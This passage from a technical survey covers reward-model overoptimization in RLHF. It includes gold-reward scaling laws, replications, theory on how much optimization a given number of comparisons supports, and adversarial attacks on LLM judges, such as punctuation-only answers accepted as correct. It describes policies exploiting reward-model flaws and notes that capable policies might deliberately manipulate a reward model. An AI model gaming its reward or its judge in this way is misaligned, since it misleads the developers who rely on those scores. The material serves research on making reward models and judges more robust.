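Training data designed to counter a specific attack works better against that attack. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that GPT-4o accepted answers consisting only of punctuation as correct up to 35% of the time. The researchers trained their own reward models on the openings of solutions, which contained no answer and were labeled as incorrect. According to the survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), this brought false positives close to zero.

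Adversarial training often protects mainly against the type of attack used in training. In experiments by Tamber and colleagues, strong training against gradient-guided edits cut that attack's success rate from 95.3% to 42.0%, but edits guided by a language model still succeeded 89.7% of the time. Training on inserted sentences almost eliminated the vulnerability to such insertions but reduced the success rate of each of the three editing attacks by less than ten points. None of this training greatly reduced accuracy. The combined training lowered average benchmark accuracy by 0.4 points at 3B and raised it by 0.9 points at 8B.

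The cause may also lie in how a reward model uses the information its network already represents. On RewardHackBench, fine-tuning on a mixture of ordinary and targeted pairs raised accuracy on the targeted flaws by about seven points on average. Using targeted pairs to adjust only the scalar head raised it by more than 20. The network must already have represented some difference between the good and flawed answers, so a larger network may not have been necessary. That difference could partly be the style of the language model that wrote the flawed versions, but the adjustment also improved accuracy on RM-Bench's hard pairs for seven of the eight models.

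### The attacker's compute and the defender's

An attack's success rate is hard to interpret without the attacker's budget, because a defense that stops most attacks at a small budget can fail at a larger one. Tamber and colleagues showed this with retrievers, models that find relevant passages for a search query. When the attack could try about 8,000 candidates, adversarial training cut its success rate from 72% to 9%. With 16 times as many candidates, adversarial training cut the rate only from nearly 100% to 78%.

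Howe and colleagues measured the compute used to attack and defend classifiers. At every model size they studied, when the defender doubled the compute used for adversarial training, the attacker needed less than twice as much compute to keep a 2% success rate. For example, if the attacker's compute grew with the square root of the defender's, a defender who used 100 times as much would force the attacker to use only 10 times as much.

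For the same amount of defensive compute, larger models took more compute to attack. If that trend continued, attacking a sufficiently large model would take more compute than defending it. This extrapolates from simple classification tasks, and no model in the study reached that point.

Larger models are harder to attack partly because they take more compute to run. Attacks on the Qwen2.5 classifiers took a similar number of steps at every size, but each step required running the model, so the same attack takes about ten times as much compute on a model ten times as large. The defender also needs more compute to train and use the larger model.

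Howe and colleagues counted the attacker's compute for a single input, whereas the defender does adversarial training once. But an attack policy like the one Bukharin and colleagues trained can also work on many prompts after a single training run. That run took about 192 GPU-hours for an 8B reward model, and retraining the reward model took another 32. Two rounds of defense raised the total compute for RLHF from 224 GPU-hours to 672.

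In ordinary policy optimization, the developer provides the compute for both the policy and the reward model, and controls how strongly the policy can be optimized against the reward model by setting the number of training steps and the strength of the KL penalty.

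## Optimizing against reward models of different sizes: the gold reward experiments

A policy optimized against a reward model usually improves at first, then produces worse responses as it overoptimizes. Gao and colleagues measured how this turning point depends on the reward model's size and training data, using a simulation in which a language model took the place of human judges. Policies optimized against larger reward models improved for longer and reached a higher peak.

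### A language model in place of the labelers

Measuring the whole rise and fall with human judges would be expensive. Researchers would have to compare policies at many stages of optimization, and the differences are often small enough to need many labels. Gao and colleagues instead treated the scores of the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as the truth. They call this model the gold reward model.

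The researchers sampled pairs of responses from a policy and labeled the response in each pair with the higher gold score as preferred. They collected 100,000 of these comparisons, set aside 10% for testing, and used the rest to train smaller reward models, called proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They also trained two even smaller proxies but excluded them because their accuracy was close to chance.

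They then optimized a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using best-of-n or PPO, and tracked the gold reward. They shifted all scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and rescaled the gold scores to a variance of 1. A gold reward of 1 therefore means responses score about one standard deviation above the starting policy's average.

One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Of 10 answers, the one that scored highest on a 12-million-parameter proxy was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Of 100 answers, the highest-scoring on the proxy was about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 but a gold score of −0.34. Results for single prompts are erratic, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many prompts.

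### Where the gold reward peaks

The formulas use d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting policy. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains the square root. When a policy changes by a small δ, its reward changes roughly in proportion to δ, but the KL divergence grows with δ². Reward should therefore rise in proportion to d at first, and Anthropic's researchers observed this for much of their training.

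For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues found that the gold reward follows

R = d(a − b·d),

and for reinforcement learning,

R = d(a − b·log d).

In both formulas, a describes how quickly optimization improves the responses and b describes how quickly that benefit wears off. The gold reward per unit of distance, R/d, falls linearly with d for best-of-n and with log d for reinforcement learning.

The gold reward peaks where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is a − 2b·d, so the peak is at

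d = a/(2b), with a gold reward of a²/(4b).

For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b·log d − b, so the peak is at

d = e^(a/b − 1), with a gold reward of b·e^(a/b − 1).

(A figure caption in the paper gives a/(2b) as the maximum best-of-n score, but this is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

Lowering b raises both peaks and moves them further out, though for reinforcement learning this requires a to be larger than b. The table uses invented coefficients to show the size of the effect.

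| Method | a | b | d at the peak | KL at the peak (nats) | Peak gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 1 | 0.25 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| Best-of-n | 1 | 0.20 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 1.25 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1 | 0.40 | 4.5 | 20 | 1.79 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1 | 0.35 | 6.4 | 41 | 2.24 |

For best-of-n, reducing b by a fifth raises the peak by a quarter, but reaching the new peak takes about 1,400 samples per prompt instead of 150. For reinforcement learning, reducing b by an eighth also raises the peak by a quarter and doubles the KL divergence at which it occurs.

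Going past the peak with best-of-n does little harm at first. With b = 0.25, using 1,400 samples instead of 150 lowers the gold reward only from 1.00 to 0.94. The gold reward returns to zero at d = 4, which would take about 24 million samples.

The reinforcement learning formula can't be right for very small changes to the policy, because its slope becomes infinite as d approaches zero. Gao and colleagues tried replacing log d with log(1 + d), which fixes this problem, but the new formula predicted rewards at larger distances much less accurately.

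### Reinforcement learning and best-of-n at the same KL divergence

Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the responses and to overoptimize them. Gao and colleagues suggest this is because best-of-n searches close to the starting policy, while each step of reinforcement learning builds on the previous one. A policy can also change in ways unrelated to quality, which increases the KL divergence without affecting either reward. So a KL divergence that is safe for one method may be too large or needlessly small for the other.

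The two methods look more alike when compared at the same proxy score. Reinforcement learning initially gained less gold reward for a given increase in proxy score, but its gold reward reached a higher peak.

A KL penalty did not improve this trade-off. At any given KL divergence, policies trained with and without the penalty had about the same gold reward, so the penalty acted like stopping training early. The penalized policies had higher proxy rewards at the same KL divergence, which widened the gap between proxy and gold rewards. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on training settings.

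### Testing the formula at n = 60,000

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000. They then extended the experiment to n = 60,000, and the formula predicted the gold rewards well. This is stronger evidence for the formula than a good fit to existing data, because they could not have chosen it to match results they had not seen.

The test extrapolated d by only 30%, from 2.4 to 3.2, which is less than the number of samples suggests. For reinforcement learning, the researchers fitted the formula to the early part of each curve and checked it against the rest. They had chosen the formula after seeing the full curves, so the check was not an advance prediction.

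The researchers could not find a good formula for the proxy score. It rose roughly in proportion to d, but a straight line did not fit well, and their fits underestimated it at large distances. The formulas describe how the gold reward falls, but a developer without a gold model sees only the proxy score and can't use them to detect the fall from that score alone.

### What changes with a larger proxy

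To isolate the effect of size, Gao and colleagues kept the 1.2B policy and the 90,000 training comparisons fixed. For best-of-n, a and b both changed smoothly, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count, and b fell as the proxy grew. For reinforcement learning, a could stay the same for proxies of every size, and only b needed to change. Larger proxies therefore had little effect on how quickly reinforcement learning improved the responses at first, but mainly delayed the point at which improvement stopped.

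The researchers suggest separate causes for the two coefficients. Suppose that the proxy score is the gold score plus independent random noise, and that both are normally distributed. Selecting for a high proxy score then selects partly for noise. For every point of proxy reward, the gold reward rises by

Var(gold) / [Var(gold) + Var(noise)].

If the noise has a quarter of the variance of the gold score, the gold score rises by an average of 0.8 points for each point the proxy score rises. Such noise makes the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score but can never make the gold score fall.

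Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those in the training data. For example, longer answers might always be better within the range of lengths in the training data, but not beyond it. A proxy that has learned to score longer answers higher would keep doing so after extra length stopped helping. On this interpretation, the decline in b means that larger reward models generalize better to unfamiliar responses. The explanation is plausible, but the experiments did not test it separately.

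The logarithmic trend can't continue indefinitely. Suppose a stays at 1 while b starts at 0.25 and falls by 0.01 with each doubling of the proxy's size. Ten doublings, about the range Gao and colleagues tested, would raise the peak gold reward under best-of-n from 1.00 to 1.67. Another ten would raise it to 5, and five more would bring b to zero, so the gold reward would never peak. A proxy might approach this limit in the simulation, because it only has to reproduce the gold model, but there is no guarantee of this when the labels come from people.

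### More comparisons

Gao and colleagues also varied the number of comparisons. More comparisons generally raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimization. But a and b changed less regularly with the number of comparisons than with proxy size, and Gao and colleagues did not give a formula for this relationship.

Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size had a validation loss close to chance, and optimizing against them barely improved the gold reward. Above that, all the proxies improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Larger proxies did not need noticeably fewer comparisons to start learning. This conflicted with some of OpenAI's other internal results, so Gao and colleagues caution that it may be specific to their setup.

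The threshold could have reflected too few training steps rather than too little data, so the researchers tested this by training some proxies on the same 2,000 comparisons four times.

| Training data | Validation loss |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.693 |
| 2,000 comparisons, one pass | 0.686 |
| 2,000 comparisons, four passes | 0.684 |
| 8,000 comparisons, one pass | 0.655 |

The proxies in the last two rows trained for the same number of steps, but only the one with new comparisons improved much. Repeating the data did not improve the gold reward after optimization either. The test deliberately covered the range around the threshold, so it does not show whether repetition would help a reward model with far more data.

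A better starting model may need fewer comparisons, as Askell and colleagues' results with preference model pretraining suggest.

Larger proxies improved faster with more data in Gao and colleagues' experiments, but larger models gained less from additional data in Shen and colleagues' experiments on four datasets. Gao and colleagues' labels had no noise, which may have left their larger proxies more room to improve. The two studies also measured different things, since Shen and colleagues did not compare policies optimized against their reward models.

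Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit of collecting new comparisons as the policy changes. Suppose the policy covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a newly trained proxy in each. If a and b stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold reward is

k × (d/k)[a − b·log(d/k)] = d(a − b·log d + b·log k).

With a = 1 and b = 0.4, a single round reaches its peak of 1.79 at d = 4.5. Covering the same distance in four rounds would add b·d·log 4, or about 2.5, and more than double the gold reward. This estimate is probably too optimistic. If each round continued to its own peak, the formula implies that the highest possible gold reward would grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Gao and colleagues note that the formula must stop holding when there are too many rounds, and they did not test it.

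### Equal loss and equal robustness

A larger proxy and more comparisons both lower the validation loss. Gao and colleagues hypothesized that two reward models with the same loss would be equally robust to optimization, whatever their size and amount of training data. If this were true, a developer could estimate robustness from held-out comparisons without training a policy, and could lower the loss in whichever way was cheaper.

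They plotted each proxy's validation loss against the gold reward from best-of-1,000 and called the result "some weak evidence" for the hypothesis. Most points were averages over several training runs, which hides differences between individual reward models. The plot also covers only one amount of optimization, about 6 nats. Two proxies could give the same gold reward there even if their gold rewards peak at different distances.

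The hypothesis could also fail in a simple way. Suppose one response in 500 has a flaw that makes a reward model greatly overrate it. Only about 0.4% of held-out pairs include such a response, so the flaw has little effect on accuracy and need not affect the loss much. But at least one such response appears among 1,000 samples 86% of the time, and best-of-n is then likely to choose it. Another reward model could have the same loss but make many small errors that do less damage.

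In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained several 44M reward models on the same data with different random seeds. The model with the highest validation loss did not overoptimize under best-of-n, while others with lower losses did. The losses differed only slightly, so validation loss may still predict overoptimization over a wider range, but the result shows that it is a poor guide for choosing between similar reward models.

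### Larger policies

Gao and colleagues tested whether a larger policy finds a reward model's weaknesses sooner. They optimized policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same 12M proxy, and repeated the experiment with a 3B proxy. The 6B policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less from optimization, but it did not overoptimize more. The gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both policies, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold rewards.

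The 6B policy also moved a shorter distance in the same number of reinforcement learning steps, so its size did not help it exploit the proxy faster. But the experiment included only two policy sizes, so it could easily have missed a trend.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) complicates this result. It trained policies of several sizes against a 4B generative reward model. When the reward model gave only a verdict, larger policies achieved better results. When it reasoned before giving a verdict, larger policies reached their peak gold rating earlier. If "earlier" refers to training steps, this is compatible with Gao and colleagues' finding, since a larger policy could change more with each step and still peak at the same KL divergence. But it suggests that a stopping point chosen for a small policy may be too late for a larger one.

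### Two preference models trained on separate data

Anthropic's researchers looked for overoptimization without a gold model, using the two preference models they had trained on separate halves of their data. They optimized policies against the "train" model with reinforcement learning and scored the responses with the "test" model. If a policy exploits an error that only the train model makes, its train score should rise above its test score.

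In one set of experiments, seven policies with 13 million to 52 billion parameters all trained against a 52B preference model. In the other set, each policy trained against a preference model of its own size. The researchers scored every policy with test models of all seven sizes.

The train and test scores agreed closely at first. They remained close for about 150,000 training samples, after which the train model gave higher scores than the test model. The researchers concluded that larger preference models are more robust, and they give two pieces of evidence:

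- Policies trained against smaller preference models eventually performed poorly according to the 52B test model.
- After 200,000 training samples, larger test models showed a greater difference in score between small and large policies.

The results for policies trained against smaller models are more relevant to overoptimization, but they do not isolate the effect of preference model size. The smaller preference models were used to train smaller policies, which were also less stable in training. Almost all the comparisons used responses from 52B models, so the small policies' responses were unlike those the preference models were trained on. Gao and colleagues avoided these problems by using the same policy with every proxy reward model.

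The wider score differences show that larger preference models distinguish better between policies, but not that they are harder for a policy to exploit.

The two preference models can also share errors, because they start from the same pretrained model and learn from similar labelers. If both overrate long answers, a policy can exploit this without creating a gap between their scores. The researchers therefore call the experiments inconclusive. A gap is good evidence of overoptimization, but close agreement does not rule it out. The researchers also limited responses to 32 tokens, which left less room for some kinds of exploitation, such as padding.

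In the same paper, crowdworkers compared versions of a policy from different stages of training, and the preference model had substantially overestimated how much the policy improved. Much of the discrepancy arose because the model's predictions were based on existing conversations to which the policy added one response, while the crowdworkers held whole conversations with the policies. When the researchers used the preference model to score the crowdworkers' own conversations, its predictions were much closer to people's choices. A gap between predicted and human ratings is therefore not always due to overoptimization.

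### Limits of the gold model

The gold model is only a rough substitute for human judgment. For the riddle about holes and water, it scored an answer about potholes that damage passing vehicles at 0.55 and "A sponge" at 0.48. A fall in gold reward may not always mean a fall in quality, especially when optimization has produced responses unlike those in the gold model's training data.

The results could be too optimistic if the proxy and gold reward models share errors. They all came from OpenAI's GPT-3 family, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that reward models' scores are substantially correlated. If a proxy and the gold model both overrate confident but wrong answers, those answers count as good in the experiment even though people would object to them. Overoptimization against human preferences could therefore start earlier than the simulation suggests. The simulation also leaves out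 cases in which labelers prefer a response that only appears to do what they want.

The labels were also unrealistically consistent, even for pairs with almost equal gold scores. Gao and colleagues tried sampling the labels with probabilities based on the score gap, but this gave noisier results. Reward models trained on human labels probably need more comparisons to reach the same gold reward, and the threshold of 2,000 may be higher for them.

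"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" also warns that its scaling laws may no longer hold for policies capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately, which the policies in its experiments were not.

### Replications with other models

Coste and colleagues repeated the experiment with open models and found similar overall trends. They trained Pythia proxies with 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters, and used a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences as the gold model. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters.

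With perfectly consistent labels, the researchers found it hard to observe overoptimization under best-of-n, even with 12,500 samples per prompt. One possible explanation is that the gold reward had not yet peaked. At 12,500 samples, d is about 2.9, and the formula puts the peak beyond that if b is less than about 0.17 times a. When they reversed 25% of the labels, overoptimization became visible, and larger proxies and more data improved the gold reward, as in the original study.

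With reinforcement learning, policies changed more slowly when they trained against the 1.3B proxy, so Coste and colleagues doubled the number of training steps for it. In a comparison at a fixed number of steps, a large reward model can look more robust only because the policy has changed less.

As an alternative to a larger reward model, Coste and colleagues also trained five copies of the same reward model with different random seeds and used the lowest of the five scores. Under best-of-n, this prevented overoptimization in their experiments, with or without label noise. The ensemble still helped with 1.3B reward models, so it can add to the benefit of size. It needs no additional pretraining, but scoring each response takes five times as much computation.

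Rafailov and colleagues found a similar rise and fall in their Pythia summarization policies. With GPT-4 as the judge, the 1B policy began to overoptimize almost immediately, while the 6.9B policy was less prone to it. Each policy is also its own implicit reward model, so the benefit could come from a larger policy or a larger reward model.

Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in d, the shape of their best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. A rise followed by a fall therefore has more support than the exact formula for reinforcement learning.

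*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) is the closest replication with current models. It uses a 70B gold model and Qwen3 proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and proposes an explicit law for the effect of the number of comparisons, which Gao and colleagues could not describe as neatly as the effect of proxy size.

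## How much optimization a given number of comparisons supports

A developer with a fixed set of comparisons has to decide how far to optimize a policy against the reward model trained on them. The law that Aouad and colleagues propose gives a theoretical answer. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of K nats, the largest achievable gain grows as

√(min{log M, K}).

The smaller of log M and K limits the gain, so optimizing further adds nothing when comparisons are scarce, and neither does collecting more comparisons when the policy has to stay close to its starting point. The formula fits the paper's experiment well, but a plain logarithm fits almost as well, and the experiment does not meet the formula's assumptions.

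### The limit set by the comparisons

The theory treats a policy as choosing one response from a very large pool. Each response has a gold reward drawn independently from the same normal distribution. Rewards are in standard deviations from the mean, so an average response scores 0. The starting policy chooses without any information about the rewards, so it also averages 0. The gain is the average reward of the response the policy chooses once it has the comparisons.

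Suppose first that every response in the pool suits the prompt. The argument then has three steps:

1. Each comparison involves two responses, so M comparisons involve at most 2M.
2. Rewards are independent, so the comparisons reveal nothing about any other response. Choosing one of those gives an average reward of 0.
3. The policy therefore can't do better than someone who knows the exact reward of all 2M compared responses and picks the best.

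What remains is to find how good the best of N = 2M normal draws is on average. Call the best draw Z. For any positive t, e^(tZ) can't exceed the sum of e^(tX) over all N draws, because Z is one of them and every term is positive. For a standard normal draw, e^(tX) averages e^(t²/2), so e^(tZ) averages at most N·e^(t²/2). The exponential of an average never exceeds the average of the exponentials, which gives

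e^(t·E[Z]) ≤ N·e^(t²/2), or E[Z] ≤ (log N)/t + t/2.

This holds for every positive t. The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2 log N), where it equals √(2 log N). The gain from M comparisons is therefore at most √(2 log 2M).

The limit is 3.8 standard deviations for 600 comparisons and 5.2 for 300,000. The true averages are slightly lower, about 3.3 for the best of 1,200 draws and 4.8 for the best of 600,000.

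### The limit set by the KL divergence

Even if the reward of every response is known, a policy can improve only by making good responses more likely, which increases the KL divergence. If rewards are normally distributed, the smallest KL divergence that raises the mean reward by g standard deviations comes from shifting the whole distribution up by that amount without changing its shape. This divergence is g²/2, so K nats allow a gain of at most √(2K) standard deviations. This matches earlier experiments, in which the gain grew with the square root of the KL divergence in the early stages of optimization.

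Best-of-n comes close to this limit when the reward model is perfect. With n = 8,192, the KL divergence is 8.0 nats and the limit is 4.0. The best of 8,192 draws averages about 3.8.

Real datasets cover many prompts, and most of their responses would make no sense as answers to a new one. Aouad and colleagues represent this with p, the probability that a given response suits a given prompt. On average, at most 2pM of the compared responses are then usable, and the two limits together become

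gain ≤ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The extra 1 allows for falling back on an average response. Lowering p has the same effect as removing comparisons. If p is 1%, 300,000 comparisons are worth as much as 3,000 that all suit the prompt, and the limit falls from 5.2 to 4.2. Aouad and colleagues call p a stylized measure of how well preference data generalizes across prompts, and it has no obvious measurable counterpart.

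### How close a policy can get

Aouad and colleagues construct a dataset that nearly reaches the limit. They take √(2M) responses and compare every pair, which uses about M comparisons. If the labels have no noise, this produces a complete ranking, and the policy picks the highest-ranked response that suits the prompt. With 300,000 comparisons, the ranking covers 774 responses, the best of which averages 3.2.

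When p is 1 and K is large, the gain from this method approaches √(log 2M), which is the upper limit divided by √2. The gain falls further below the limit when few responses suit each prompt. At p = 1%, about eight of the 774 ranked responses would suit a given prompt, and the best of eight averages 1.4, a third of the upper limit of 4.2. The formal result requires p√(2M) to be at least 4, which means that about four or more ranked responses must suit the average prompt.

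With noisy labels, the method ranks each response by the share of its comparisons that it wins. Errors average out as the ranking grows, so the law keeps its form, but the proof's bound on the reward lost to noise is too loose to be of much use for realistic datasets. If the noise scale, which divides the reward gap in the Bradley-Terry formula, equals the standard deviation of the rewards, the bound drops below one standard deviation only for rankings of about 10³⁵ responses. In practice the method should work with far fewer. If each of 774 responses is in 773 noisy comparisons, I roughly estimate that the error near the top of the ranking is about 0.2 standard deviations.

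### Choosing a KL budget

Aouad and colleagues recommend increasing K in proportion to log(pM). Their construction can use about log √(2M) nats when p is 1, and the upper limit allows twice that. The table converts this range into values of n for best-of-n.

| Comparisons | Useful KL divergence (nats) | Corresponding n |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 3.5 to 7.1 | 90 to 3,300 |
| 10,000 | 5.0 to 9.9 | 380 to 54,000 |
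| 300,000 | 6.7 to 13.3 | 2,100 to 1.6 million |

These ranges are too wide for choosing n, but the rate of change is more informative. Doubling the comparisons adds between 0.35 and 0.69 nats to the useful budget, which justifies multiplying n by a factor between 1.4 and 2. These numbers would not apply directly to reinforcement learning, because Gao and colleagues found that it needs a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement.

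The theory also does not predict that the gold reward will fall when K is too large, because it assumes an ideal proxy, which scores each response at its expected gold reward given the comparisons. Maximizing that score maximizes the expected gold reward, so excess optimization brings no benefit but does no harm. Real reward models overrate some responses, so the gold reward could peak well before K reaches log(pM).

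*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) presents a related model in which optimizing a poorly informed reward function does cause harm, leading to worse outcomes than random behavior would. Like Aouad and colleagues, Marklund and colleagues assume that rewards are independent. But Aouad and colleagues assume that a response nobody has compared is on average as good as one from the starting policy, whereas Marklund and colleagues assume that random behavior is mostly harmless and that most of the outcomes a very capable system could bring about are bad.

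Marklund and colleagues prove that a reward function must contain a minimum number of bits of information about the true reward to avoid this. A comparison supplies at most one bit, so their result implies a minimum number of comparisons, which they argue is impractically large for complex environments. With less information, a limited amount of optimization can still improve on the starting point. Their assumption looks more realistic when optimization produces gibberish that a reward model overrates, and the milder one for best-of-n with a modest n, where every candidate is an ordinary response.

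### The experiment with a 70B gold model

Aouad and colleagues tested how the peak gold reward depends on M. A 4B Qwen3 chat model wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. The gold model, a 70B reward model built on Llama 3.3, labeled 300 pairs per prompt, or 300,000 in total. The proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons. The gold and proxy models come from different families, so shared errors are less likely than in the study by Gao and colleagues.

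The evaluation used 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each. For each proxy, the researchers recorded the highest average gold reward across many values of n up to 8,192. They then fitted a + b·f(M) to the results from ten dataset sizes, with four choices of f.

They repeated the analysis with exponential tilting, which gives each of the 8,192 responses a weight that rises exponentially with its proxy score. This approximates the policy that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty would ideally produce. To produce noisy labels, they sampled each preference from the Bradley-Terry probabilities, which reversed 33.6% of the labels. The table gives R², the share of the variation in peak gold reward that each formula explains.

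| Proxy | Labels | Optimization | √(log M) | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Noiseless | Best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4B | Noiseless | Tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

With noiseless labels and best-of-n, √(log M) explained 98.9% of the variation for the 1.7B proxy and 97.2% for the 4B proxy. Growth in proportion to M or √M fitted badly in every case. Log M fitted nearly as well as √(log M), and slightly better for the 0.6B proxy with noisy labels. √(log M) fitted significantly better than log M for the two larger proxies with noiseless labels, but not for the 0.6B proxy with either kind of label.

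### Why the two logarithmic formulas are hard to separate

The two formulas have almost the same shape over this range. The table shows how much of the total rise between 600 and 300,000 comparisons each formula predicts at other dataset sizes, if all four formulas agree at those two points.

| Comparisons | √(log M) | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 49% | 45% | 14% | 3% |
| 300,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
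| 600,000 | 109% | 111% | 143% | 200% |
| 300 million | 185% | 211% | about 3,300% | about 100,000% |

Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the two logarithmic formulas differ by at most about 4% of the total rise. The difference would still be modest with a thousand times as many comparisons as the experiment used. For a developer, choosing between them matters much less than ruling out the faster-growing formulas.

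The percentage increase in gold reward from more comparisons depends on the intercept a in the fitted formula a + b√(log M). From 600 to 300,000 comparisons, √(log M) rises by 40%, from 2.53 to 3.55, and another doubling adds 2.7%. The gold reward rises by the same percentages only if a is zero. With hypothetical values of a = −2 and b = 1, it would nearly triple, from 0.53 to 1.55, and the next doubling would add 6%. The theoretical limit has no free intercept, so a high R² is weaker evidence for the theory when the fit includes one.

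The square root also depends on assuming that rewards are normally distributed. If very good responses became rarer only at an exponential rate, the reward of the best of N responses would grow in proportion to log N, and the theory would predict growth in proportion to log M. If rewards had a maximum, the growth would eventually stop. Aouad and colleagues checked the gold scores for four prompts, and in all four the distribution had a longer tail of bad responses than of good ones. Growth slower than √(log M) would therefore not be surprising on a wider range of data.

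### What the experiment leaves untested

In the theory, rewards are independent, which rules out generalization. Learning that one clear explanation beats a muddled one would give no information about any other clear explanation. But the evaluation used new responses to new prompts, so none of the responses that the proxies scored had appeared in a comparison. Under the theory's assumptions, the gain would have been zero, so all of the measured improvement came from generalization.

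The experiment also compared each response only once, whereas the theory compares each response with every other. If rewards are independent, a single comparison can at most identify the better of two draws, which is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, so adding more pairs would not raise the gain above that. The experiment therefore supports the formula as a description of the data, but not the explanation behind it.

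Three features of the training complicate the description too:

- The number of comparisons rose only through the addition of prompts, always with 300 comparisons each. The smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. The improvement could reflect the variety of prompts as much as the number of comparisons, and a dataset with one comparison per prompt might follow a different curve.
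- Each training step used 600 comparisons, and each proxy saw its data once. The proxy with 600 comparisons therefore received a single update to its weights, and the one with 300,000 received 500. Gao and colleagues checked for this problem by repeating a small dataset, and the same check would help here.
- The recorded peak may not be the true one if the gold reward was still rising at n = 8,192. Coste and colleagues saw little overoptimization at n = 12,500 with noiseless labels, so this could easily have happened for the better proxies.

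The researchers also used the gold model to find the best n, which a developer with only a proxy could not do. They did not train a policy, and a trained policy can find overrated responses that would never appear among 8,192 samples. The noisy labels followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly, while human errors are often systematic. Aouad and colleagues list human preferences, policy training and adaptive data collection as future work. Their paper dates from September 2026, and no independent replication seems to have appeared.

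### Another route to the same formula

A different line of theory may explain why the formula fits despite the generalization. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, take the reward model as given and measure its mean squared error, ε², on the starting policy's responses. They ask how far any method must fall short of a target policy. In the worst case, the shortfall is at least

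¼√(C·ε²),

where C measures how rare the target's responses are under the starting policy. For a target that produces only the best 1/k of the starting policy's responses, C equals k. A more ambitious target therefore needs a more accurate reward model. Huang and colleagues also give an algorithm that matches this limit up to a constant factor.

If ε² falls as a power of the number of comparisons, M^(−α), then k can grow in proportion to M^α while the shortfall stays constant. The top 1/k of a normal distribution averages about √(2 log k), so the gain grows as √(2α log M). This has the same form as the law of Aouad and colleagues, but it does not require independent rewards, because ε² measures errors on new responses. The argument is only a sketch, because Huang and colleagues assume rewards have a maximum, which normally distributed rewards do not, and nobody has shown that ε² falls as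 a power of M in these experiments.

Huang and colleagues also prove that best-of-n can fall short of the best achievable reward even with a well-chosen n. But *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proves that best-of-n with a suitable n is close to optimal when quality is measured by win rate against another policy instead of by expected reward.

Some theoretical results describe much faster returns to data. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) contrasts classical results, where a policy's shortfall shrinks at best as 1/√M, with newer results for KL-penalized training, where it shrinks as 1/M. These rates are compatible with √(log M) because they describe how quickly a policy approaches the best one for a fixed penalty. Aouad and colleagues instead let the KL budget grow with the data, so the best achievable policy keeps improving.

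### Choosing which responses to compare

Aouad and colleagues assume that the developer picks all the pairs before seeing any labels. Using earlier labels to choose later pairs can give much more optimization from the same number of comparisons. In a knockout tournament without label noise, each comparison eliminates one response, so 300,000 comparisons find the best of 300,001 responses. That response averages about 4.6 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 3.2 for the best of 774 fully ranked responses. The limit of 5.2 still applies, because each response that enters the tournament is a new draw.

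*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) tested adaptive collection of comparisons with trained policies. The experiments started from a 9B Gemma model and simulated human choices with a reward model based on the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro. They used one comparison per prompt, for up to 200,000 prompts. The ordinary method collected all its comparisons from the starting policy, trained a reward model, and then trained the policy. The adaptive method updated the reward model and the policy after every 64 comparisons. For each prompt, it generated 16 responses and requested a label for the pair on which an ensemble of 100 small reward heads disagreed most.

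The adaptive method needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match the ordinary method with 200,000. Asghari and colleagues fitted the win rate against the starting policy with

win rate = 1 − 0.5(M/a)^(−b),

and extrapolated that a million adaptive comparisons would match a billion ordinary ones. The tenfold saving is a measurement, but the thousandfold saving depends on the formula holding far beyond the data. The adaptive method also included a change to the policy update that prevented performance from collapsing during training, so the choice of pairs does not account for the whole improvement over the ordinary method.

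This formula is closer to log M than to √(log M). The share of comparisons that the policy loses falls as a power of M, which under the Bradley-Terry model means the score gap grows roughly in proportion to log M. The conversion is approximate because the win rate is an average over prompts with different score gaps.

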